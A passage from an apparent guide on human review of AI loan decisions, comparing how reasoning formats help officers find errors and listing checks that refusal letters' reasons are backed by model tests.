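| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the right step, among those who picked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 95.5% (21 of 22) |
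| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 57.1% (12 of 21) |
| Smaller questions answered in turn | 22% | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 90.5% (19 of 21) |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 52.2% (12 of 23) |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0% | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 73.2% (30 of 41) |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 60.0% (15 of 25) |

The false alarm rates rest on so few cases that the difference between 2 and 5 could easily be chance. The difference between 21 of 22 and 12 of 21 in finding the error is less likely to be. People noticed that something was wrong at least 91 per cent of the time in every format, so plain steps mainly helped them locate the error. The format that people liked best was one of the worst for locating it, which is a good reason not to choose a review screen based on which one officers prefer.

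Reviewers may notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct ratings, but they rarely changed their own ratings. A lender should therefore record both whether an officer disagreed with the model and whether the decision changed.

These results suggest showing reasoning to a reviewer when the reviewer can check each step against something else. For example, an officer can compare "income of 2,400 euros" with a payslip and recalculate 37.5 per cent. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports this emphasis on evidence. It compared the features of explanations that people trusted with the features that predicted a correct answer, and only grounding in evidence was in the top six on both lists.

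The officer cannot tell from the sentence "Eight months is a short time in a job" whether length of employment caused the refusal. The officer needs the table of test results to check that.

### Checks before the lender sends the letter

1. **Trace each reason to a test.** The lender should store the test runs behind every reason in the letter, along with the model version and settings. If a reason has no test behind it, the lender should test it or take it out.

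2. **Look for a missing reason.** The engineer changes the facts that the letter names to acceptable values. If the model still refuses, there is another reason. The engineer then restores those facts and changes the others, alone and together. If the model now approves, the letter has probably left out something that mattered.

3. **Try the advice as written.** The engineer enters the exact figures in the letter, together with any side effects, such as the shorter time in a job after a change of employer. If the lender has changed its model or credit policy since the decision, the engineer should also try the advice on the current system, because that is the one the applicant will face next.

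4. **Have lay people read it.** Statements about what would have changed a decision are not always easy to follow. In a study with loan applications, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), explanations of this kind tended to lower people's understanding of what was on the screen. The lender should give the template to people outside the company and ask them why the applicant was refused, what the applicant could change and how to object. It should also ask what would happen if the applicant cut the debt payments to 700 euros. If readers answer that the lender would have to approve the loan, they have taken "usually approved" as a promise, and the lender needs to reword that sentence.
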